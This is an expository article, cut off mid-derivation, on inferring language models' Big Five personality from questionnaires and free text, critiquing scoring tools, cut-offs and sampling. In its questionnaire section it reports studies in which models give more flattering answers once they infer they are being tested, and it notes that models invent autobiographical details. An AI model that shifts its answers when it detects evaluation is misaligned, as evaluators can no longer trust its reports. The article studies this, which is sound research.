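# Inferring a language model's personality from the text it writes: trait scores, cut-offs, resampling and invented self-description

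## Personality traits, questionnaires and the turn to free text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Since about 2022, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure the personality of such models, much as psychologists do with people. Most give the model a questionnaire. A smaller number let the model write freely, for instance a diary entry or a social media post, and infer its traits from features of the text. This form of text mining produces a trait score, a number meant to measure how strongly a trait such as extraversion shows in one text or across a model's texts. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) point out in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that personality profiles of models are used in safety assessments and in research that uses models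 as stand-ins for human participants.

### Traits and the Big Five

In psychology a personality trait is a lasting pattern in how someone behaves, thinks and feels. *Personality testing of large language models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2024) quotes a definition of personality as "a relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristic", which psychologists infer from a person's behaviour, attitudes, feelings and habits. For example, seeking out company year after year, at work and on holiday, is good evidence of extraversion, but a single loud evening is not.

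Most research on the personality of language models uses the Big Five, a set of broad traits. Openness (O) covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, and conscientiousness (C) covers diligence and self-control. Extraversion (E) covers energy and sociability, and agreeableness (A) covers kindness and willingness to cooperate. Neuroticism (N) is proneness to anxiety, low mood and irritability. Each trait is a continuous scale, and most people fall somewhere in the middle.

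The five traits came out of the study of vocabulary. In 1884 the British scientist Francis Galton looked through a dictionary for words about character and estimated that it held a thousand. Such counts are based on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people coin words for the differences between them that matter most. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected nearly 18,000 English terms for describing people, about 4,500 of them for traits. Later psychologists shortened the list and used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups descriptions that tend to apply to the same people. People called hard-working, for example, are more likely to be called prepared and less likely to be called messy. Several research teams arrived at five such groups.

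People's traits are faintly reflected in what they write, so an extravert's posts differ slightly, on average, from an introvert's. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models, estimate people's Big Five traits from their Facebook status updates, and compared the estimates with the same people's questionnaire scores. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring that figure gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 8 per cent. Programs trained specially for the task do about as well.

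### From answers to a trait average

A personality questionnaire collects self-report: the respondent reads a series of statements and rates how well each one fits. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, a review of the field, reproduce one item from the Big Five Inventory:

> I see myself as someone who is helpful and unselfish with others.

The respondent answers each statement with a number from 1 (disagree strongly) through 3 (neither agree nor disagree) to 5 (agree strongly). A high number suggests more agreeableness on some statements but less on others, such as one about tending to find fault with others. Scorers reverse the answers to these reverse-keyed statements by subtracting them from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4, and then average all the answers for the trait. Someone who gives 5 and 4 to two forward statements and 2 and 1 to two reversed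 ones has an agreeableness score of (5 + 4 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 4.5.

The common version of the inventory has 44 items, eight to ten for each trait. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave it to GPT-5 and averaged the scores over 20 runs. The table shows these averages next to those from a large human sample.

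| Trait | GPT-5 | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 2.11 | 3.04 |

If its scores are taken at face value, GPT-5 is unusually diligent and calm. Sakai and colleagues add that the scores vary little. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was between 0.16 and 0.37 across the runs, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 in the human data. They interpret this as a sign of a stable personality, but they are comparing repeated runs of one model with differences between people. A person who filled in the same form 20 times in an afternoon would probably also give similar answers each time.

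### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In a process called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position.

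A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token *i* the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* the software draws it with probability

*p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup>

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that after the words "This morning I felt" only three continuations are possible: "tired" with probability 0.5, "happy" with 0.3 and "lost" with 0.2. At temperature 1 these figures stand. At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the favourite wins more often, and at temperature 2 they flatten to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and the same prompt gives almost the same text each time. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns that the setting with the steadiest results may also be the one least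 like ordinary use. Not every model offers the choice. GPT-5 has no meaningful temperature setting, according to Sakai and colleagues, and its answers still varied from run to run.

A word sampled early can change the rest of a text. After "tired", the model is likely to write about sleep or work, and after "happy", about something else. The two texts may get different trait scores even though the model and the prompt were the same. Each text is one of many the model could have written, so a score for the model has to be based on a good number of them.

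The model's stage of training also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text, so given the first line of a diary, it continues the diary in whatever voice the line suggests. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and converse, usually with a stage that rewards the answers people prefer. Given the same line, it may write a diary entry or offer to help write one. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and compared base models directly with their instruction-trained versions. The comparison suggested that the further training also shifts trait scores towards traits that people find desirable.

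### Why questionnaires for models came under suspicion

A questionnaire works only if the answers depend on what the statements say. With language models they often depend on something else.

A model's trait scores can change with the wording of the prompt. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) gave models the same personality questions through three prompts with the same meaning, and each model's scores differed greatly between prompts. Reversing the order of the answer options also changed the scores, which it does not do in people. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of question order by giving open models questionnaires in 250 different orders, at temperature 0 so that random sampling could not explain the differences. Even in models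 with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), the answers to a given question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Rewriting the items to suit a language model did not make the answers more stable, and letting models reason before they answered mostly increased the spread.

That figure applies to single questions, and an average over eight or ten of them will usually move less. Models also differ in how sensitive they are. *CAPE* (2025), which presents a framework for testing personality in context, reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo kept stable profiles under three ways of ordering the questions, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted a good deal.

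Another objection is that models give answers that make a good impression, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha et al., 2024) varied how many questions a model saw. When a model saw enough questions to infer that it was taking a personality test, its scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait. GPT-4's answers moved by 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 88th percentile.

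Newer models can shift in the same way. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, play 50 invented characters with known traits. The models answered as each character twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating items, all nine models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits, giving 45 shifts in total. When the models instead had to choose between two equally flattering statements, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant. Because the models were told to look good, this result shows how easily answers to rating items shift under instruction. The evidence that models shift their answers unprompted comes from Salecha and colleagues, who tested older models.

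Meyer and colleagues found a plainer fault: many models lean towards one end of the scale whatever the statement. Take "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", which measure neuroticism from opposite sides. A respondent who reads them should agree with one and disagree with the other. A model that leans towards high numbers may answer 4 to both. If θ is the respondent's true trait level and *b* the lean, then on a five-point scale

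average answer to forward statements = θ + *b*

average answer to reversed statements = 6 − θ + *b*

Differences in θ move the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in the lean, *b*, move them in the same direction. The correlation ρ between the averages across many respondents therefore shows which dominates, and the share of the differences due to the lean is (1 + ρ) / 2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among 56 chat models, so the lean's share was 9 per cent for people and 84 per cent for models. Across all five traits, the lean accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people and 81 to 90 per cent of those between models.

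Most of those 56 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models leaned less, though still more than the average person. Some models lean up the scale and others down it, so the lean is not simply a habit of saying yes. It is also separate from social desirability, because a model that gives flattering answers will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", and that pattern changes θ, not *b*. Zierahn and colleagues tested a larger set of models with items adapted for them and got a compatible result, with differences between models making up only 3 per cent of the total variation in scores. On this evidence, a Big Five questionnaire is a poor way to tell models apart.

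The answer format also causes problems, because researchers have to extract a number from the prose that models produce. Wen and colleagues report that many chat models decline questions about personal opinions and experiences, and base models are not trained to follow instructions such as "reply with a number". Sakai and colleagues repeated a question until they got a valid number, whereas Tosato and colleagues threw out a whole run after one invalid answer. Under either rule, the scores describe only the occasions when the model complied. Valid answers can also be uninformative. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number to all 300 statements. Some statements, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a program.

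### Reliability, validity and free text

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and validity is how well a score measures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too heavy is perfectly reliable, but its readings are wrong. Putting a known weight on the scale would expose the error, but weighing the same person repeatedly would not, because the readings would all agree.

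This fault is mild because the scale still ranks people correctly and shows when someone loses a kilogram. A scale that reads 75 whoever steps on it is just as reliable but measures nothing. Lin's example is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which settles at its highest mark and stays there.

Poor reliability limits validity. The correlation between a score and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40 can reach a correlation of at most about 0.63, even when the other measure is perfect. Lin also discusses a stricter requirement from measurement theory, that a score is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Body weight clearly exists, but whether a language model has anything like neuroticism is one of the questions the research has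 to answer.

Wen and colleagues report that some researchers doubted that models built to generate text could choose meaningfully among numbered options, and analysed what the models write instead. Models' self-reports also correlate only weakly with their behaviour. Free text avoids several of the problems with questionnaires. It has no answer options to reorder and doesn't require the model to answer with a digit, and base models can produce it as readily as chat models.

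The wording of the opening prompt may still affect what a model writes, and the training that produces flattering questionnaire answers may also produce cheerful prose. The scoring tool, whether a dictionary, a trained classifier or another language model, adds its own errors. Models also invent first-person details, such as a childhood, a marathon or a bad back, and the tool may score these like any other text.

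A trait score given to a free text could reflect a disposition of the model that would show again under quite different prompts. It could also come from the prompt, the tendencies of the scoring tool, or a life story that the model made up while writing.

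## How a text is turned into a trait score

Researchers use four kinds of tool to turn a text into a trait score. The oldest counts words that appear in a dictionary. Trained classifiers use patterns that separate, say, extraverts from introverts in a collection of human writing. Entailment models estimate whether a text implies a statement such as "this person is outgoing", and chat models can rate a text on request. Nearly all the evidence on the accuracy of these tools comes from human writers, because people can also fill in a questionnaire, and researchers can compare the score with their answers.

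### Counting words

The best-known dictionary is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which the psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues developed. It sorts words into categories such as negative emotion, social life and first-person singular pronouns. The software looks up each word of a text and calculates the percentage of words in each category. In the sentence "I felt lonely and worried today, so I stayed in", two of the ten words, "lonely" and "worried", express negative emotion, so that category gets 20 per cent. "I" occurs twice, so first-person singular pronouns also get 20 per cent.

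To get from these shares to a trait score, researchers need a sample of people who have both written something and filled in a questionnaire. They can then fit an equation such as

trait score = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

where each *x* is the share of words in one category and each *b* is the weight that best predicts the questionnaire scores. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LMLPA*, summarise what such research has found. People who use many negative emotion words tend to score higher on neuroticism and lower on conscientiousness and extraversion. Extraverts use more positive emotion words, and their language is more informal and assertive. A single sad paragraph can therefore move three trait scores at once.

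With a dictionary, anyone can see which words produced a score, and the same text always gets the same result. But counting words ignores context. "I was never lonely or worried" has as many negative emotion words as "I was always lonely and worried". The counts also depend heavily on the topic, since a cheerful person describing a funeral will use sad words. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) add in *Humanity in AI* that different dictionaries sort words by different criteria, so combining several can introduce errors.

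### Classifiers trained on human writing

A classifier learns its weights from labelled examples. Most of the work described here used student essays from a 1999 study by Pennebaker and Laura King, each labelled with the writer's Big Five traits. The students wrote down whatever was on their minds, and one essay begins, "Well, here we go with the stream of consciousness essay". The collection is now usually called the Essays dataset. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, count 2,467 essays and 1.9 million words, or about 770 words per essay.

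The dataset labels each essay yes or no for each trait instead of giving it a score. The two groups are almost equal in size. For extraversion, for example, 1,276 essays have a yes and 1,191 have a no. These labels are convenient for training, but they lose information. A student just above the dividing line gets the same label as the most outgoing student in the sample, and a different label from a nearly identical student just below the line.

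Researchers usually train a classifier on about four-fifths of the essays and keep the rest for testing. During training, the software adjusts the classifier's parameters so that its predictions fit the labels better. The trained classifier produces a probability for each trait in a new text. If it gives a text a probability of 0.62 for extraversion and the text cut-off is 0.5, it flags the text as extraverted. Accuracy is the share of test essays for which the flag, or its absence, matches the writer's label.

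Zhang and colleagues used the classifier PsyAttention on language models. The same research group had introduced it in *PsyAttention: Psychological Attention Model for Personality Detection* (Findings of EMNLP 2023). Its inputs are a set of psychological features, which are numbers that describe the text's language as LIWC categories do, and a representation of the text like those a language model computes. An attention mechanism, a component that learns how much weight to give each input, helps the classifier deal with features that overlap or conflict. Other researchers have combined the two kinds of input differently. The classifier in *Psycholinguistic Tripartite Graph Network for Personality Detection* (2021), for instance, links a person's posts through the LIWC words and categories they share.

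Zhang and colleagues chose PsyAttention because they wanted a tool that would be unaffected by hallucination, meaning false or irrelevant statements by the model. They argue that a classifier with psychological features can give results without analysing the content of a text. But PsyAttention does analyse content, because by their own description it combines psychological features with text features. The psychological features also depend on content. If a model invents a lonely childhood, the word "lonely" counts towards negative emotion just as it would in a true story. Features such as sentence length or punctuation depend less on the subject, but Zhang and colleagues did not test a version that used only those.

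Zhang and colleagues compared PsyAttention with two language models on the Essays dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, by continuing its training on the training essays. They prompted GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning it. The table shows the percentage of correct labels. The guessing column shows the accuracy of always choosing the more common label, calculated from the counts in Rajput and colleagues.

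| Trait | Guessing | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | PsyAttention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 51.5 | 52.6 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 50.8 | 58.6 | 58.9 | 64.2 |
| Extraversion | 51.7 | 53.5 | 60.9 | 64.1 |
| Agreeableness | 53.1 | 57.8 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| Neuroticism | 50.0 | 50.9 | 60.9 | 65.6 |

PsyAttention is clearly better than guessing, but it still gets about one label in three wrong. The test set had about 490 essays, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly four points, and PsyAttention's small lead over Llama 3 on openness could be due to chance. The GPT-3.5 figures may be somewhat too low because the prompt allowed the answer "not sure", which can never match a yes-or-no label.

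Most other studies report correlations instead of accuracies. If the tool's scores and the true scores both follow a bell curve, and each is cut in half at its median, then a correlation *r* between them corresponds to

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

A correlation of 0 corresponds to 50 per cent accuracy, 0.3 to about 60 per cent and 0.5 to about 67 per cent. PsyAttention's average of 65.8 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48, and GPT-3.5's average of 54.7 per cent to about 0.15. The correlation of 0.29 that Peters and Matz found for Facebook posts corresponds to about 59 per cent. These rough conversions help to compare results reported on different scales.

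Simpler methods come fairly close to PsyAttention. In *Pushing on Personality Detection from Verbal Behavior* (2022), a neural network that used only psychological and linguistic features reached an average accuracy of 60.04 per cent, close to an earlier classifier built on the language model BERT. Rajput and colleagues point out that programs that only weigh word frequencies have reached 60 to 80 per cent on single traits in several datasets. Much of what classifiers pick up may therefore be vocabulary, which depends on the topic as well as the writer.

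### Testing what a text implies

Developers train an entailment model on pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, to estimate whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Ana cycled to work" implies "Ana went to work", contradicts "Ana stayed in bed all day" and leaves open whether Ana likes cycling. To score personality, a researcher uses the text as the premise and a statement about a trait as the hypothesis. This method is called zero-shot because the model has seen no examples of the scoring task, such as essays with personality labels.

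Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022), in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, applied this method to text from GPT-2, GPT-3 and four other language models. Their hypothesis was "This response is characterized by" followed by the name of a trait. They compared the two ends of each trait directly: extraversion with introversion, agreeableness with antagonism, conscientiousness with disinhibition, emotional stability with neuroticism, and openness with "closeness". They had also considered scoring the two ends separately, or using only one label per trait, such as "extraversion". With only one label, a low probability could mean either that the text showed introversion or that it had nothing to do with the trait.

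For each trait, the comparison gives a probability *p* for the desirable end. Karra and colleagues converted it to the questionnaire scale by linear interpolation, which amounts to

score = 1 + 4*p*

Suppose a model has written "I'm more of an introvert", and the entailment model gives extraversion a probability of 0.1 and introversion 0.9. The extraversion score is then 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 3, the middle of the scale.

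The comparison leaves some ambiguity in scores near 3. A text by someone who is moderately outgoing may score near 3, but so may a text about the boiling point of water, which gives no reason to prefer either label. Karra and colleagues had a version of this problem with long documents, nearly all of which scored close to 3. They explain that such documents mix conflicting traits with sentences that express no trait, so they split the documents into sentences or short paragraphs and scored those.

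Each language model was given the 50 statements of a Big Five questionnaire as opening lines and continued each one 30 times, producing 1,500 texts. The model's score for a trait was the median score of those texts. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest agreeableness, at 4.41, and GPT-2 the lowest, at 3.41. However, the opening lines strongly influence the texts. GPT-2 continued "I don't talk a lot" with a text that included "I'm more of an introvert", and most writers who had to continue that opening line would sound introverted.

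The scores also depended on how much of each answer the researchers fed into the tool. For GPT-2, they compared scoring the whole answer, scoring only its first sentence, and taking the median score over all its sentences. Agreeableness scores changed least between these methods, and openness scores changed most. GPT-2 was the same throughout, so these differences came entirely from the scoring.

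Karra and colleagues cite earlier work in which entailment scores of people's written answers correlated strongly with their questionnaire scores, but they didn't repeat that check. They also scored samples of text used to train language models, including English Wikipedia, and the scores were mostly above the neutral 3. Agreeableness was the most prominent trait in the Wikipedia sample. Wikipedia articles have many editors who try to keep themselves out of the text, so a high agreeableness score there is more likely to come from the tool or the subject matter than from anyone's personality.

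### Language models as raters

A chat model can score a text from an instruction that describes the trait and asks for a number from 1 to 5. It might give "I cancelled dinner again and read by myself, which was lovely" a 2 for extraversion. Unlike a word count, it can take negation, irony and context into account. But because it is a language model, its ratings can change with the wording of the instruction and the order of the options, as a model's self-reports do.

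Zheng and colleagues built a complete test for language models around such a rater. With advice from five psychologists, they rewrote the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory as open questions about language. "I see myself as someone who is depressed, blue" became "To what extent do you generate text expressing sadness, hopelessness, or low energy?" The model under test must answer in one sentence that includes a frequency word such as "often" or "rarely" and gives a reason. A second model then rates the answer on a five-point scale, for example from "very conservative" to "very open".

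To check the ratings, three people who knew the Big Five well scored the same 44 answers by GPT-4 Turbo. Their scores correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with those of GPT-4 Turbo as a rater, at 0.75 to 0.84 with those of Llama 3 8B, and at 0.70 to 0.81 with those of BART, an entailment model. Agreement was high, but the answers were easy to rate because each was a single sentence about one trait and included a frequency word.

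Zheng and colleagues also reversed the rating scale and measured agreement between the two sets of ratings with Cohen's weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.88 when GPT-4 Turbo was the rater, but only 0.40 when the same model filled in the ordinary questionnaire with the scale reversed. Llama 3 failed a reversal test, with a kappa of 0.28, so they stopped using it as a rater even though it had agreed well with people under one ordering of the scale.

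A further check used Cronbach's alpha, which is high when answers to the items for one trait rise and fall together. It ranged from 0.87 for extraversion to 0.94 for openness, and 0.8 is usually considered good. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the 250 sets of answers behind these figures, each after reading a short life story and a description of its supposed personality. For the highest level of agreeableness, the description was a list of phrases such as "very warm" and "very kind". If a model follows such instructions, its answers to the items for a trait will agree. The alphas therefore show that the test can detect a personality written into the prompt, which is easier than finding one in a model without such a prompt. A statistical analysis of the same answers suggested four underlying dimensions instead of the expected five.

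The questions also rely on self-report. When asked about its range on creative topics, GPT-4 Turbo replied that it often had a limited range because "I feel more comfortable sticking to what I know and have experience with". A rater can score that answer as conservative, but would have to read GPT-4 Turbo's stories to find out whether their range is really limited.

### How well raters do on human speech and writing

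Results for people are sharply divided. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with the participants' self-reports about as well as, or better than, ratings by people who know a person usually do. Averaging the seven models' scores gave the best agreement. The scores also predicted everyday behaviour and mental health. According to the University of Michigan's press release, *Say what's on your mind*, older methods of text analysis did not do nearly as well.

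The diaries in such studies are short. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, which applies the same method to psychiatric symptoms, participants spent about a minute each day describing that day's most significant event. Software transcribed the recordings, and six models rated the transcripts, which averaged 120 words.

Longer texts have not always produced better scores. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had three models rate interviews in which people talked about recent experiences, and compared the ratings with questionnaire scores from 518 of the interviewees. No correlation for a whole trait was above 0.25, and the highest for a single questionnaire item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy". The ratings had little validity even though GPT-4o mini's trait scores were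 very consistent when it rated the interviews three times, with reliabilities between 0.81 and 1.00. The correlations were close to zero with only the first 100 tokens of an interview, but they were higher with 1,000 tokens than with the full transcript.

GPT-5 mini, a newer model, did no better on the same collection of interviews. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between −0.09 and 0.16, and asking the model to reason step by step made almost no difference. Its scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness were off by more than 1.4 points on average, on a scale four points wide.

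Fine-tuning on labelled interviews improved scoring for some traits. GPT-4.1 mini reached a correlation of 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness in the better of two training runs. The correlation for extraversion was 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in the other, and for openness it was slightly negative in both. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for written answers in a workplace setting. There, scores agreed better with self-reports when the researchers had adapted the scoring model more closely to the task, and models working from a prompt alone did worst.

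The high figure for conscientiousness may be partly due to the sample. The participants came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or trauma, students and other local adults, and the questions differed between studies. A fine-tuned model could learn to recognise a firefighter and predict the average firefighter's score. The published correlations pool all five groups, so we can't tell how much of the figure comes from recognising the group and how much from detecting differences between people within it.

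The questionnaire in these interviews also had only two items per trait, and its internal consistency was just 0.43 for openness and 0.69 for conscientiousness. Because unreliability limits correlations, even a perfect rater's scores could have correlated with the questionnaire at only about 0.65 for openness and 0.83 for conscientiousness. This may help explain the poor results for openness, but not why GPT-5 mini managed only 0.16 for conscientiousness when a fine-tuned model reached 0.72 against the same questionnaire.

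Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues suggest that they may disagree with Wright and colleagues partly because the two studies used different kinds of text. An interviewer's questions restrict what people talk about, while a stream of thought can cover any topic. Wright and colleagues also averaged over several models, which cancels out some of each model's errors. No one can yet predict from a rater's general ability how well it will do on a new kind of text.

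### Trait cues in unguided essays

If essays reveal their writers' traits, a language model trained on them might learn to express those traits. Rajput and colleagues tested this with five models, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned the models on the Essays dataset, with each student's trait profile attached to the essay. Each trained model wrote an essay and, with that essay still in its context, answered a Big Five questionnaire. The researchers tried to produce all 32 (2<sup>5</sup>) profiles that result from setting each of the five traits to high or low.

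Training made the questionnaire answers more consistent. Rajput and colleagues used three prompts, which asked for the answer as a number, a phrase or a letter, and the spread of answers fell by about 15 to 33 per cent. For GPT-3.5 with numbered answers, the variance fell from 1.80 to 1.23. But no model matched more than 3 of the 32 profiles on all five traits. Gemma 7B matched 3 before any training on the essays and only 2 after ordinary fine-tuning. Random guessing would match one profile on average, and three or more about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers tested several dozen combinations of model and training method, so a few would be expected to match 3 by luck alone.

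Rajput and colleagues contrast this with accuracy on single traits, which was close to that in earlier studies. The two results are compatible because a tool can be fairly accurate on each trait and still get all five right much less often. If it gets each trait right 62 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right about 9 per cent of the time (0.62<sup>5</sup>), or about 3 profiles in 32. PsyAttention's accuracies would give about 12 per cent by the same calculation, and even 80 per cent accuracy on each trait would give only 33 per cent.

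Rajput and colleagues describe two essays for which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 got one of five traits wrong. In the first, a student who lives at home describes a great night out and longs for more fun. The model labelled the student extraverted, but the student's questionnaire gave the opposite result. The researchers think the model gave too much weight to the wish for a social life and too little to the account of a restricted one. In the second, a student calls tomorrow's calculus class boring and hopes for no homework. The model wrongly predicted low conscientiousness because it did not take into account that the student also knew what was coming and was planning around it.

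Rajput and colleagues conclude that unguided essays lack the cues to convey a full personality. They recommend texts about particular situations, or conversations in which a program asks for more information when its estimate of a trait is uncertain. This makes sense, because a student who writes about whatever comes to mind may never mention anything that bears on, say, agreeableness. A question about a quarrel with a flatmate would at least raise the subject.

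The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The evaluation prompts printed in the paper specify which traits the model should show, for example by asking it to answer "as if you are positive in openness". If the profile test used this wording too, the models failed even when the prompt gave them the target profile, so missing cues in the essays can't fully explain the failure. Most of the models were also small, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. Wright and colleagues got good results partly from streams of thought, which are much like the student essays. The safer conclusion is that unguided writing contains cues to personality, but that they are faint, uneven across traits and easy to confuse with the topic.

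### From human writers to machine text

These accuracy figures for human writing may not hold for text by a language model. A classifier trained on the Essays dataset learned which words went with which questionnaire answers among a group of students in the 1990s. A person may write about a night out partly because they like going out, while a model may do so because the opening sentence mentioned a bar. The classifier will treat both texts the same way.

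Machine texts also differ from the essays in length. Zhang and colleagues found that the essays average 672 words. The texts they collected from language models averaged between 38 words, for Flan-T5, and 3,952 words, for GPT-Neo, with ChatGPT at 386. They acknowledge that the classifier is less reliable on short texts, and they use this to explain why it flagged so few texts by Flan-T5 and BLOOM. But BLOOM's texts averaged 867 words, longer than the essays, so something else about them must explain why so few were flagged.

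A tool can also rank people correctly and still get the level wrong. A correlation on human text shows only whether people who are higher in a trait get higher scores. But researchers studying a language model often want to know whether it is above or below a fixed point, such as the human average or the middle of the scale. The raters that Zhu, Jin and Coifman tested gave far too many people high scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness. If such a rater gives a language model 4.2 for agreeableness, the score may reflect the rater's tendency to score high. Scoring human texts on the same topics with the same tool would help to detect this.

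Researchers can measure a tool's error on human writers by comparing its scores with the writers' questionnaire scores. The obvious substitute for a language model is its own questionnaire answers, but these are unreliable for the same reasons that led researchers to use free text. If the text score and the questionnaire score disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong, and if they agree, both may reflect the same cheerful tone from the model's training.

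One way around this is to change what the score is meant to measure. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Personality Detection* (2019), a review of the field, distinguishes a person's own personality from perceived personality, which other people attribute to them. Perceived personality varies between observers, but it doesn't require the writer to have an inner life or to give honest answers. Researchers can ask a group of readers how outgoing the author of a machine text seems, then check whether the tool gives similar ratings. The three human raters in the study by Zheng and colleagues did roughly this for 44 short answers by one model. A check on longer texts would have to cover the models, topics and lengths that researchers want to use the tool on. It would show how well the tool predicts readers' impressions of a text, but researchers would still have to find out whether the same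 model makes the same impression when it writes about something else.

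## The sentence-continuation study and its scoring rule

Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the first sentence of a student essay and had it continue the text, rather than asking it to describe itself. Their classifier, PsyAttention, then checked the continuation for each of the Big Five traits. The study is a useful worked example because its appendix prints the counts behind the scores, so readers can recalculate the results.

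### From opening sentence to flagged text

The models were given only an opening sentence, or seed text, with no question, instruction or description of a character. One seed was "I feel refreshed and ready to take on the rest of the day", and another was "I miss the way my life used to be a little bit". For each seed text, the Essays dataset recorded which traits the student who wrote it had.

The researchers tested 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the results are not direct evidence about the models in use today. They treated six as base models: Meta's LLaMA and Llama 3, BLOOM, GPT-Neo, GLM4 and Flan-T5. However, Google had already trained Flan-T5 to follow instructions. The other eight were chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4o, ChatGLM and Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made by training LLaMA on instructions and example answers.

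Each continuation gets a number that depends on two things: whether the student had the trait, and whether PsyAttention flags the continuation for it.

| | Continuation flagged | Continuation not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Student had the trait | 3 | 1 |
| Student lacked the trait | 5 | not scored |

The model's trait score is the average of these numbers. The rule seems meant to score a model highest when it shows a trait that the seed text did not encourage. If an introvert's opening sentence leads to an extraverted text, the extraversion presumably came from the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the values 1, 3 and 5 are "relatively subjective".

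The table shows the resulting scores for eight of the models. The last row gives the average questionnaire scores from a large human sample, which the researchers used for comparison.

| Model | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 1.30 |
| LLaMA | 1.92 | 3.08 | 3.31 | 2.20 | 2.27 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.93 | 3.09 | 3.71 | 2.85 | 2.75 |
| Llama 3 | 2.13 | 3.24 | 3.31 | 3.10 | 3.16 |
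| Alpaca | 2.30 | 4.03 | 3.91 | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| ChatGPT | 2.23 | 3.95 | 3.97 | 3.43 | 3.70 |
| Llama 3 Chat | 2.92 | 3.59 | 3.90 | 3.27 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o | 2.70 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 2.67 | 3.13 |
| People (questionnaire) | 3.44 | 3.60 | 3.41 | 3.66 | 2.80 |

Conscientiousness and extraversion are high for most of these models, and openness is low for all of them. Chat models mostly score higher than base models.

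### Rebuilding the scores from the counts

For each model and trait, the appendix gives the number of flagged texts out of 120, and how many of those began with a sentence by a student who had the trait. Let *n* be the number of seed texts by students with the trait, *U* the number of flagged continuations among these, and *F* the number of flagged continuations among the rest. The first group then contains *U* texts worth 3 and *n* − *U* texts worth 1, and the second contains *F* texts worth 5. Adding these up and dividing by the number of scored texts gives

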